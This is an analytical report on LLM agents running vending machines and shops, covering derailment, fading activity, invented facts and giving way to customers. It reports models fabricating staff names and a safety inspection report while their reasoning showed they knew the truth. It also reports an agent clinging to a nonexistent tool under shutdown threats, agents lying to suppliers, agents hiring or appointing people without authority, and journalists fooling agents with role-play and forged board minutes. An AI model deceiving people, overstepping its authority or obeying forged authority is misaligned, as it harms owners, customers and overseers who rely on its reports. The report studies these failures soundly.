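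This experiment is stronger evidence than the Vending-Bench traces because the researchers changed the history directly and kept the task the same. However, adding up numbers is very different from running a shop. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of judgement. An agent may also repeat an error because it lacks the ability to do better.

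The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward may make a model aim for success instead of a likely continuation, and that the model approaches each turn more independently because the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well, because the checks used up the context window and contained errors of their own.

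Later work found that reasoning only partly solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models mathematics, science, programming and puzzle problems, each with one or two failed attempts at it. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On a set of competition problems from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 19% when shown one failed attempt, while GPT-5's fell only from 88% to 82%. Most models remained biased towards the failed approach even when the prompt labelled it as wrong.

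The different results may come from the tasks. In the adding task, an earlier wrong total has no bearing on how to look up the next word. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model makes a new attempt at a problem just after seeing someone get it wrong. An agent that cannot fill its vending machine is in the second situation, since each new attempt follows a record of failed explanations for the same problem. The study's leading models, from 2025, lost much less accuracy than the small ones. That fits the decline of dramatic derailments, but Cheng and colleagues tested these models only on mathematics.

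Repetition could also have kept the o3-mini loop going. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a call that has just failed. It cites earlier research in which a sentence became more likely to recur the more often it appeared in the context. Each time o3-mini wrote out a command as plain text, it added another example of the wrong format to its own context.

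Two agents can create a similar loop by writing to each other. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic put Claudius and its chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, in a shared Slack channel to discuss strategy. Staff sometimes came in to find that the agents had been chatting all night. One business discussion turned into mutual congratulations on "eternal transcendence". Seymour Cash claimed that in 12 hours and 47 minutes revenue had gone from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle and added its own final confirmation.

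Both agents ran on the same model, so neither was likely to treat the other's messages as strange. There were also few customers or suppliers at night to bring the conversation back to the shop. Anthropic linked the episode to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", its name for the tendency of conversations between Claude models to drift towards spiritual themes.

Anthropic eventually stopped the exchanges with what it called "more aggressive prompting". If prompting alone was enough, this was a setup failure. Anthropic did not report how often the conversations occurred before and after the change. An owner could also limit how many messages two agents may exchange without outside input, which would prevent the loop but not improve either agent's judgment.

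### Why recovery matters more than the error rate

If a single mistake ruins a run, the chance of failure grows with the run's length. A Vending-Bench run has 2,000 messages. Counting each message as one step, an agent with a 99.9% chance of performing each step correctly would have a 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, chance of completing the run without a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues give a general formula for this. If *p* is the probability of getting one step right, the chance of a faultless run falls to *s* after *H* steps, where

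*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a one-half chance of completing 693 steps without an error. At 99.99%, it has the same chance of completing about 6,930 steps. An improvement that would hardly be noticeable in a test of single steps therefore makes the run ten times as long. This may be one reason agents improved so quickly at long tasks while their scores on short ones rose only slightly.

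The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Self-conditioning violates the first two assumptions. The third is unrealistic for most businesses, where an agent can reorder a missing product or correct a price the next morning. Performance over a long run depends on how often the agent derails and how soon it gets back to work.

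Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of derailing on any given day. If it never recovers, it lasts 100 days on average. Now give it a 50% chance each day of recovering from a derailment. In the long run, the share of days on which it is working is

*r* / (*r* + *d*),

where *d* is the daily chance of derailing and *r* the daily chance of recovering. That gives 0.50 / 0.51, or about 98%. The next table applies the same model to a full year in which the agent starts out working.

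| Daily chance of derailing | Daily chance of recovering | Share of the year spent working |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 46% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |

Halving the number of derailments still leaves the agent idle or off course for more than half the year. Even a modest ability to recover helps far more. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the daily rates for a business agent. The model also assumes that recovery is equally likely however long the agent has been off course. If wrong messages accumulate in the context and make further ones more likely, recovery should get harder with time. Backlund and Petersson observed that agents rarely recovered from a derailment, which is consistent with this but could have other causes. An agent can also do lasting damage in a single day, for instance by giving away its stock.

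Deleting an agent's mistakes from its context may help it recover. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models lasted longer when they could see only their most recent turns. But that task requires only the latest total, while a shop manager needs to remember suppliers, debts and promises. According to *Feedback That Backfires*, clearing the context also removes the diagnosis of the problem along with the bad example.

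Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when someone corrects an agent's history but leaves the mistake in place. They stopped agents partway through a task, after the agents had entered a wrong value, and saved the state of the conversation and the software environment. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then continued from 319 of these saved points with different versions of the history.

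In one version, the researchers left the mistake visible and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value. The models then got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, although the wrong one was still in the system. The models then got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history.

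The experiment cannot show exactly why one edit helped and the other hurt, because the edits differed in more than whether they were true. For example, the note came as a message from the user, while the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own action. A second experiment supports the same general point. When a database change had not taken effect, the model completed the whole task 45% of the time if told that the change had failed, but only 28% if told that it had succeeded. When the change had taken effect, telling the model so raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

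The Vending-Bench agents also worked from a false record, but they created it themselves by treating an expected delivery as complete. A harness could address this by showing each open order next to the actual stock, with a line such as "expected today, not yet in storage". Nobody has tested this change in Vending-Bench, but if it worked, it would prevent the most common derailment without requiring a better model.

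### Fading activity and drift in newer models

Leading models now seldom derail as dramatically as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and Andon Labs believes the best ones no longer struggle with coherence. One of the company's charts, on the website of the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), shows the year-end balances of leading Western models on Vending-Bench 2 rising by about $800 for each month later that a model was released. The chart leaves out models that lost money, so it doesn't show how often weaker ones still break down. Better bargaining could also explain the rising balances, but agents could hardly earn thousands of dollars over a simulated year if they regularly abandoned the business in the first few weeks.

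The tendency of agents to do less as a run goes on has been more persistent. It already appeared in Vending-Bench, where every model used its tools much less after about day 120. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day, apparently because nothing forced it to act.

*MerchantBench* measures this in models from 2026. Its agents can act on their online shops twice a day, so they have 60 opportunities every 30 days. The benchmark takes each agent's least active 30 days and calculates the share of opportunities in which it used at least one shop tool. Three human participants, none of whom had run an online shop before, scored 100%. The models scored between 10.6% (about six of 60 opportunities) and 99.4% with the bare ReAct harness, and between 17.8% and 66.1% with the fuller Hermes harness.

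Under ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max, for example, used its shop tools in 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter and 23% in the last. The share of its tool calls spent checking for problems with suppliers rose from 14% to 34%. It was reacting to events and had largely stopped looking for new products or revising prices.

An agent with less to do may be right to act less often, and activity alone does not bring in money. Qwen3.7-Max finished with about 59,500 yuan under Hermes, more than any other model under either harness, despite an activity score of 22.2%. The rule-based baseline was active throughout the year and finished with 24,500 yuan. Models that used more tools and tried more products tended to earn more, but with wide variation. The low scores show that the agents stopped tending their shops regularly, but not how much money this cost them.

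The harness does not seem to be the main cause of the loss of coherence. Moving from ReAct to Hermes raised the activity score of five models and lowered it for three, so neither harness was consistently better. Even in its quietest month under ReAct, which provides only a basic loop, GPT-5.6 Sol was active in 99.4% of its opportunities. At least one current model can therefore stay active for a full year, which is evidence against a fundamental limit shared by all language models and suggests that different training could help the others. A harness that requires a short weekly review of prices and products might be a simpler remedy, but the benchmark did not include one.

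Some agents also still abandon their businesses outright. In one run under Hermes, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, although it still had useful actions available. It took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities. Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved similarly in the original Vending-Bench, with much the same effect on its business. It wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

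Drift can be harder to notice because the agent's decisions seem reasonable one at a time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 began removing weak products to direct more customers to the rest. In the simulation, each product attracts its own demand, so removing one does not help the others. The agent had also been told in its instructions that empty slots reduce the shop's exposure, but its range still shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

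On day 282 of one run, Qwen3.7-Max mistook day 285 for the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots, with 83 days still to go. Its instructions gave the length of the run as 365 days, so the loss of an old message does not fully explain the error. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed and the simulation continued.

The calendar soon showed that Qwen3.7-Max was wrong, but nothing so obvious contradicted Opus 4.8's theory about customers. If the shop earned less, the agent could blame the season or the remaining weak products, and remove more of them. Memory notes help an agent remember, but they can make this problem worse, because a false theory recorded in them can reappear months later as an established fact. A note might be easier to correct if it included the evidence for the theory and a date to test it, not just the conclusion.

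The gap between models and people in *MerchantBench* is too large for fading activity alone to explain. The human participants finished with an average of about 217,600 yuan, and the best combination of model and harness reached 27.3% of that. GPT-5.6 Sol under ReAct made about 7,300 tool calls, close to the participants' 8,300, but earned less than a fifth as much. The participants moved into more expensive products as their cash grew and changed what they sold to suit the season, while several models kept buying in much the same price range all year. The comparison involves only three people, who used a dashboard designed for humans, but the difference is large and all three were beginners.

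The shortened CEO-Bench test suggests that poor results don't always come from the length of a run. An agent can stay active and remember its goal but still make bad decisions because it has the facts wrong.

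## Invented facts and promises the agent could not keep

Claudius took payments through the payment app Venmo, but for a time in the spring of 2025 it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Anthropic lists this as a *hallucination*, a statement that a model presents as fact although nothing supports it. When a customer asks where to send money, the most likely next words are an account name, and a model without access to the real name may produce a plausible one instead.

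### Four kinds of false claim

An agent can be wrong about the world, its own past, what it is able to do, or what it is allowed to do. Each error would show up in a different record, so a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

| Kind of claim | Example | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the world | The shop sells tea | Stock list |
| False memory | The agent attended a contract signing | Log of the agent's past actions |
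| Promise without means | The agent will deliver the goods in person | List of tools, stock and bank balance |
| Commitment without authority | The agent will hire a guard | Instructions and the law |

According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna told a reporter that Andon Market sold tea, which it did not. The magazine Resident adds that Luna claimed to have ordered the tea from a particular vendor. If so, Luna made a false claim about its own past actions as well as about the store's stock.

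The harness may be partly responsible. Luna wrote with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but spoke with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, which PYMNTS describes as faster and cheaper but more easily confused. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that Luna corrected the claim about tea by email minutes later. Luna evidently had access to the correct information, but the voice model had answered without it.

Any of the four kinds can also be a lie, which is a claim the agent believes to be false. An agent's beliefs are hard to establish, so a practical test is whether its records, such as notes or written reasoning, show that it knew the claim was false when it made it. This test can confirm a lie but cannot rule one out, because an agent does not always write down what it knows.

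### Sarah and the blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius, the agent in Project Vend, described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". During the night it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

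The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius eventually noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes now described a meeting with Anthropic security at which it had learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. The meeting never happened. It gave this explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

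Anthropic's account does not suggest that Claudius was lying, since it describes no record of the agent knowing the truth and saying something else. The conversation with Sarah and the contract signing were false memories, and Claudius promised a delivery it had no means of making.

Each invention also made the next one more natural. An agent that remembers attending a signing must have a body, and with a body it could deliver drinks. Earlier mistakes in a model's context encourage further ones in a similar way, but this account of the episode is only an interpretation. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It does mention that Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in its setup, such as being told in its instructions that it was communicating by email when it was actually using Slack.

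The recovery is as worrying as the breakdown, because Claudius replaced one false story with another that happened to let it carry on working, instead of checking its records, finding that Sarah had never existed and withdrawing the claim. Its notes still described the meeting with security, so if Claudius read them later it would "learn" that Anthropic's staff had tampered with it for fun.

### Promises without the means to keep them

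When an employee at Andon Market forgot her credit card and asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna immediately offered to send the money by Venmo, but Entrepreneur reports that Luna had no Venmo account. Claudius, which ran on an older model, had similarly made up an account for customers to pay into.

Elsewhere, Luna can describe what it can and can't do reasonably well. The Andon Market post written in its name lists a bank account, purchasing tools, email, Slack and a phone system, and says that Luna has no body and cannot create accounts on some websites. If Luna could look up the information in the post, it probably made the offer to the employee because it didn't check that information before answering.

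A Claude Sonnet 4 agent running a vending machine made much larger promises. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a "Happy Hour" in which the agent offered everything for $1, including special orders. When a customer asked whether that covered a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, the agent added one to his order for $1.

The agent also sold store credit at $1 per $50 of credit. One customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent agreed. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After he spent another $13 of the credit on his other orders, he had $48,987 left, apparently without having paid the shop anything.

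Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but the shop had only about $1,001 and could not have honoured most of the credit. The agent multiplied and subtracted correctly but did not compare the result with its bank balance.

When someone then asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent recognised the problem. It sent Andon Labs an urgent warning, estimating that the goods would cost $493,345 against revenue of $40, and eventually cancelled orders. But the same warning counted the customer's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although he seems to have paid with the shop's own credit, in which case the shop probably never received the money.

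Andon Labs has found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan is feasible can correct its behavior, which suggests that the failure is shallow. But the reminders came from employees or well-meaning customers, so it is unclear whether an agent would check a plan's feasibility unprompted while handling many orders.

### Onions and a security guard

In the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius to agree immediately on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, welcomed the idea and proposed a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the market price had risen, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop.

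This was a bet on the price of onions. If onions had cost $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140, and it charged nothing for taking the risk. Both agents were ready to go ahead without asking whether the deal was legal, until another staff member told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Seymour Cash apologised and cancelled the plan. The Act refers to trading under the rules of an exchange, so a lawyer might dispute whether it covers a private deal between a shop and a customer.

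Few human shopkeepers would know about the Onion Futures Act either, so Claudius's response to theft is a better comparison with ordinary management. When an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour.

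Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage it offered was well below California's minimum. When another colleague pointed this out, Claudius replied that the job would need approval from the CEO, Seymour Cash, anyway, though his approval would not have made the wage legal. Claudius apparently knew its authority was limited but mentioned this only after someone objected.

The same kind of job offer can be legitimate in another business, as it was when Luna recruited staff for Andon Market. An agent therefore has to know the rules of its own business to tell whether it may hire someone, because general knowledge of shops is not enough.

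Agents have also given away positions of power. During a vote to name the new CEO agent, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the project's supervisors had to reverse the appointment. Andon Labs describes another agent that created a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman.

### When the agent knew better

Andon Labs writes that it is hard to distinguish deception from hallucination and forgetfulness. Its agents sometimes gave customers false information about the status of special orders. Most of the time this seemed unintentional, and the agents apologised and corrected themselves when challenged. In some cases the correct information was no longer in the context window, and in others the agent failed to use a tool that would have confirmed it.

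In an exchange that was harder to classify, GPT-5 said that it used an internal script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and stop before payment, leaving a person to place the order. It had no such script. When Axel Backlund asked for details, the agent named the tool, listed its inputs and described its output. After he threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, the agent offered to stop using the script but did not admit that it had never existed.

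Andon Labs presents this as close to intentional deception. The agent had reason to doubt its story, since the list of tools in its context window did not include the script, but it may not have noticed the contradiction. The published exchange includes no reasoning in which GPT-5 acknowledges that the script is imaginary, so the story could also have been a persistent hallucination.

The evidence is much clearer for gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI whose written reasoning Andon Labs published. When Lukas Petersson asked the agent who made sure its prices were fair, it described a four-person pricing and finance team that did not exist. He asked for their names. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no names and should not fabricate any. It then made up four and told him that at least two team members reviewed every price change.

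Petersson also asked the agent for the vending machine's latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the agent repeatedly acknowledged that it had no file and could not send email. At one point it considered providing a made-up link and wrote, "But we must be honest: we cannot guarantee it's real. But it's fine."

The agent's reply contained a link to a supposed PDF, an inspection date and a finding that there were no fire hazards. The agent also claimed to have emailed him the report. Judging by the agent's own records, this was a lie. It could have had serious consequences, because an owner might rely on such a report instead of having someone inspect the wiring.

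In practically all the deception that Andon Labs found in 2025, the agent made something up to please the person asking. Some newer models have lied to gain an advantage. In the simulations, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered, according to Inc., and Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

Andon Labs also found that Fable 5 rationalised its behaviour to itself more than any other model it had tested. This makes an agent's reasoning less reliable as a test for lying, because a deliberate falsehood may look like an honest mistake if the reasoning contains an excuse instead of an admission.

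During the vending competition, Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices with rivals could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements. TechRepublic reports that the model later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, including proposals to divide up products or set minimum prices. Seymour Cash dropped the onion contract after a warning, but Opus 5 had already identified the relevant law itself. It may have forgotten its own warning or put profit first, and a reminder would probably help only if it had forgotten.

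### Why false claims cost a business more

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can check it before acting on it. When an agent manages a business, both the agent and other people often act on its wrong answers.

An agent's mistakes last when it records them in its memory notes, because a note about a meeting that never happened looks the same as a note about a real one. If Claudius had written the false Venmo account in its notes, it could have kept sending customers there for weeks. Made-up ledger entries can mislead the agent in later decisions in the same way.

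People act on what the agent tells them. A customer may send money to the wrong account, and an employee who expects an advance may not look for another way to pay for lunch. The business then has to compensate them or lose their trust, even if the agent corrects itself the next day.

In June 2026, two doctors tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna, the AI agent managing the store, was offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorized to take payment. The doctors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent failed payment links and contradictory instructions, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The mugs arrived broken. The customers had no way to tell whether Luna had hallucinated the links, and faulty software could also explain them, so the incident is not clear evidence of hallucination.

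An agent that guesses prices can lose money steadily even if its guesses are right on average, because customers choose which guesses to accept. Suppose a special item costs the shop $90 and sells elsewhere for $100. The agent does no research and quotes $60 half the time and $140 the other half. Its average quote is $100, which would earn the shop an average of $10 per item if customers accepted every quote. But customers will take the $60 offers and turn down the $140 ones, so the shop loses $30 on every sale.

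Claudius similarly quoted prices for the metal cubes without doing any research. Overoptimistic delivery times probably also attract customers and disappoint them later.

### Checks before quoting

For the second phase, Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its product research tools whenever a customer requested a new item. Before this, it would often reply immediately with a low price and an unrealistic delivery date. Afterward, prices tended to be higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts the requirement to follow procedures among its most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that help human employees avoid familiar mistakes.

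This is reasonable evidence that unresearched quotes were largely a setup failure. It would be stronger if Anthropic had published the share of wrong quotes before and after the change. The newer model and the better research tools, which the company says helped a lot, may also explain part of the improvement.

The checks covered what an item would cost and when it would arrive, but not whether the agent had the right to make the deal. In the onion case, Seymour Cash researched wholesalers and found one price range, $0.50 to $0.80 a pound. The contract price of $0.65 was the middle of that range. The research made the offer look more careful but did not reveal that the contract might be illegal.

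Adding a chief executive, Seymour Cash, did not provide an independent check either, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. One person noticed the legal problem with the onions, and another questioned the security job.

People were also the last safeguard in Andon Labs' other vending machines. One agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing language-processing algorithms after a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on them, but a human reviewer stopped the email. As in Project Vend, a person also had to complete every purchase, so a false promise could not turn directly into an order. That protects the owner's money, but the agent may already have told the customer to expect the goods by the time a reviewer rejects the purchase.

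Software can prevent some of the simpler errors. With payment links, for example, the agent no longer has to type an account name. Order records similarly help with questions about deliveries, if the agent checks them before answering.

Catching false claims after the fact is harder. In 2025, Andon Labs used other language models to monitor its agents in real time, but to save money it showed the monitors only short stretches of conversation, and they often could not verify what an agent said. It also periodically had a reasoning model search larger portions of the history. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that a system at Andon Market continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. To catch the claim about tea, such a system would also need information about what was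 on the shelves.

Andon Labs has counted 27 late arrivals that Luna excused, but does not appear to have published a similar count of Luna's false statements. The cases from 2026 show that newer models still invent facts and make promises they cannot keep, but without a rate for either year, it is unclear whether they do so less often than Claudius did.

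## Giving way to customers, suppliers and staff

An agent shows *pushover behaviour* when it grants a counterparty's request, or believes a counterparty's claim, against the interest of the business and without good reason. Granting such requests is *generosity*, and a generous agent may know what a discount will cost and still agree to it. Believing such claims is *credulity*. A credulous agent doesn't check when a customer says that the owner has already approved the discount. A strict agent can also be credulous, because someone who wants free stock can give the agent a false rule to enforce.

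Eagerness to please cannot explain every poor decision. Anthropic reports that in the first phase of Project Vend, a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six-pack costs $15 online in the United States, so accepting would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85 before delivery costs. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. It may not have noticed the margin.

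### Discounts and free items

Customers got discounts from Claudius mostly by asking for them on Slack. It handed out many discount codes, then let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. If everyone spends about the same, the discount lowers the shop's average price by almost 25%. An item that costs the shop $2 and is listed at $2.50 would sell for about $1.88, a loss of 12 cents.

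Claudius told the employee that this was an excellent point. After further discussion it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It had agreed with the employee as readily as with the customers who wanted discounts, so its plan to abolish them may have been another case of giving way.

Andon Labs found that agents in its vending machines gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly told them not to. Customers could also change what an agent focused on. One customer asked an agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent later sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 in a "Happy Hour", and it gave the buyer ten out of ten for both scores. Andon Labs thought the agent was far more focused on these scores than on profit.

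### A chief executive built on the same model

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic put Claudius under a chief executive, Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts and giveaways. Seymour Cash could set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. It told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval and that every price had to have a margin of at least 50%.

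After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, according to Anthropic. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled.

A refund usually costs more than a discount, so counting discounts alone can be misleading. In an invented example, a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10, costing $300 in total. If discounts fall by 80% to 20 and refunds triple to 30, the total rises to $340. Anthropic did not publish the actual amounts, and the business was also growing, so refunds would have risen even under a strict manager. Still, the company concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

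The margin rule may have encouraged the switch. It restricted the price Claudius could charge, but Claudius could sell at full price and later refund an unhappy customer without breaking the rule.

Anthropic attributes Seymour Cash's weaknesses partly to its running on the same underlying model as Claudius. A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one bad request in five, both will accept only one in 25 when their mistakes are independent, but one in five when they make the same mistakes.

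Two copies of a model have the same training, so an appeal that persuades one will often persuade the other. They can still behave differently if they have different instructions or information, and the fall in discounts suggests that Seymour Cash's instructions had some effect. But Seymour Cash learned about many cases from Claudius, so it could receive a colleague's summary of a customer's doubtful claim without the conversation that might have raised suspicion.

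In one Andon Labs deployment, a chief executive agent supervised two agents that ran daily operations. The chief executive said yes too often. Disobedience does not seem to have been the problem, since Andon Labs saw no case in several months of an agent overruling or bypassing the chief executive. A chief executive built on a different model might have had different weaknesses, but Anthropic did not report trying one. Anthropic could also have set a refund limit in the payment software, where customers could not have argued for an exception.

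### False votes and forged documents

Claudius mistakenly announced an employee, Mihir, as chief executive after a vote to name the new agent. Mihir had proposed "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted a colleague's unproven claim that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius treated Mihir himself as the winner.

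Claudius believed that people had cast votes it had not seen, and it also confused choosing a name for an agent with choosing a person for the job. Requiring everyone to vote from their own account would have prevented the first mistake, but probably not the second.

Sometimes an agent cannot check who it is talking to. Andon Labs' Slack integration originally showed its agents only each user's name. Pranksters created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to complete the purchase. This was largely a setup failure, since even a suspicious human would have struggled to tell two users apart by name alone. Showing agents a unique identifier for each account would fix it.

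Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested both weaknesses much harder. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, wrote the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished. The three-week trial began in mid-November 2025. At first the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, dealt with only a handful of people and was strict about the rules. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

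The investigative reporter Katherine Long spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. It then declared a one-day "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", in which everything was free. But Rob Barry, her newspaper's director of data journalism, then told the agent that it was violating a nonexistent company rule about disclosing someone's identity and had to stop charging for goods, and the agent set every price to zero.

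Around the same time, the agent approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer setup, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special orders. Long came back with a PDF that purported to show the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She had also forged minutes of a board meeting in which the board suspended Seymour Cash's powers of approval and all for-profit sales.

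Claudius passed the news to Seymour Cash. The two agents discussed it, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

The new setup had made the newsroom's agents better at refusing requests, so Long stopped asking for favours and gave them forged minutes from a fictitious board that outranked even the chief executive. An agent that has learned to follow procedures and obey its superiors may even be more vulnerable to this approach, because forged minutes look like a procedure. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes an experiment in which language models talked to each other in roles such as manager and employee. Models in the junior roles gave way more easily and complied more often with unsafe instructions from their superiors.

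Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window was filling up, which made it easier to lose track of goals and priorities. Long's 140 messages are consistent with this. But the first agent also faced many more attempts once the channel had 70 members. If each member had a 2% chance of finding an argument that worked, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 76%, even if the agent became no easier to persuade. The second failure followed a new kind of evidence as well as a longer conversation. Showing the forged minutes to an agent with an almost empty context window would help to separate these explanations.

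The owner could also take the shop's pricing policy out of the agent's control. If only two named accounts can change the policy, even a convincing forged document has no effect. This would protect the prices, but the agent would be just as easy to fool about anything the software does not control. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, treated the failures as a list of things to fix and said that earlier models would have done far worse.

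### Luna as an employer

Luna's treatment of staff at Andon Market is better evidence of everyday generosity, because the employees were doing a normal job and had not been assigned to break the system. Entrepreneur reports that in the first four months Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Staff arrived late 27 times, and Luna answered with some version of "no worries" or "no stress". Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop in the mornings, called Luna probably the most lenient boss she had ever had. Another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had.

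LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a blog summary of Andon Labs' study of Luna and the café's agent, Mona, adds that seven of the approved requests came with less than 48 hours' notice. The agents also paid above the market rate and raised their offers when applicants negotiated. Luna let one employee work every day in May to save for a car, which the post says broke California labour law. This could have harmed both the business and the employee. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one".

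Some of this leniency may have been reasonable. A good manager approves leave for an illness or a family emergency, and the published figures do not include the reasons for the requests. But approving every request without arranging cover is harder to defend in a shop with three employees.

The leniency probably explains little of the shop's losses, which come mainly from high rent and low sales. Entrepreneur reported a loss of $62,000, but that may have been the money the shop had left, since LobsterBlog gives the balance in mid-August as $61,186. The loss would then be closer to $39,000.

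Luna was also strict at times. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour in a security camera image and tightened the staff handbook's phone rules in response. Nobody was asking Luna for anything at that moment, and it may be easier for an agent to write a strict rule than to refuse a particular person, though one example is weak evidence.

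The most closely documented case ended in the summer of 2026 with the dismissal of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, says that the employee also once opened the shop 68 minutes late, bought snacks for personal use on the company card and left the shop floor without permission. Luna had written a handbook six days before it hired the employee. The handbook set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and dismissal for further ones. But Luna forgot the handbook and recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

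The Next Web reports that the agent had also issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it only ever said "no worries", unless Andon Labs considered the warnings too mild to count.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. The human manager then told it there had already been warnings, and after further prompting it agreed to dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

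The first recommendation may have been correct rather than lenient. The handbook required a formal warning before a dismissal, so a warning was the right next step if Luna did not know about the earlier ones. Its failure at that point was in memory and record-keeping. The months of inaction are better evidence of leniency, because an employee who is late for three shifts in four is an obvious problem even without a handbook.

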